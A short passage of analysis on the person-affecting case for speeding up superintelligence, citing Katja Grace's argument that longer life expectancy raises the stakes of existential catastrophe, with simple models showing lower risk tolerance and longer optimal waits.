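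Katja Grace made a more general version of this point about a decade earlier, in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 27*. She agrees that the person-affecting view probably favours speeding up many technologies as things stand. But once people have even a modest chance of living much longer, she argues, they would lose much more in an existential catastrophe, so they should become more cautious.

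In the simplest model, suppose that people have an even chance of a 1,400-year life expectancy without superintelligence, and otherwise have 40 years left. Their life expectancy is then 720 years, and the highest risk they should accept from an immediate launch falls from 97 to 49 per cent. In the timing model, if medicine raised life expectancy to 200 years, the best wait for an AI whose risk started at 20 per cent and fell by 10 per cent a year would rise from 8 months to more than 15 years. A narrow AI tool that helped doctors slow ageing would therefore give people alive now both longer lives and a reason to wait for a safer superintelligence.
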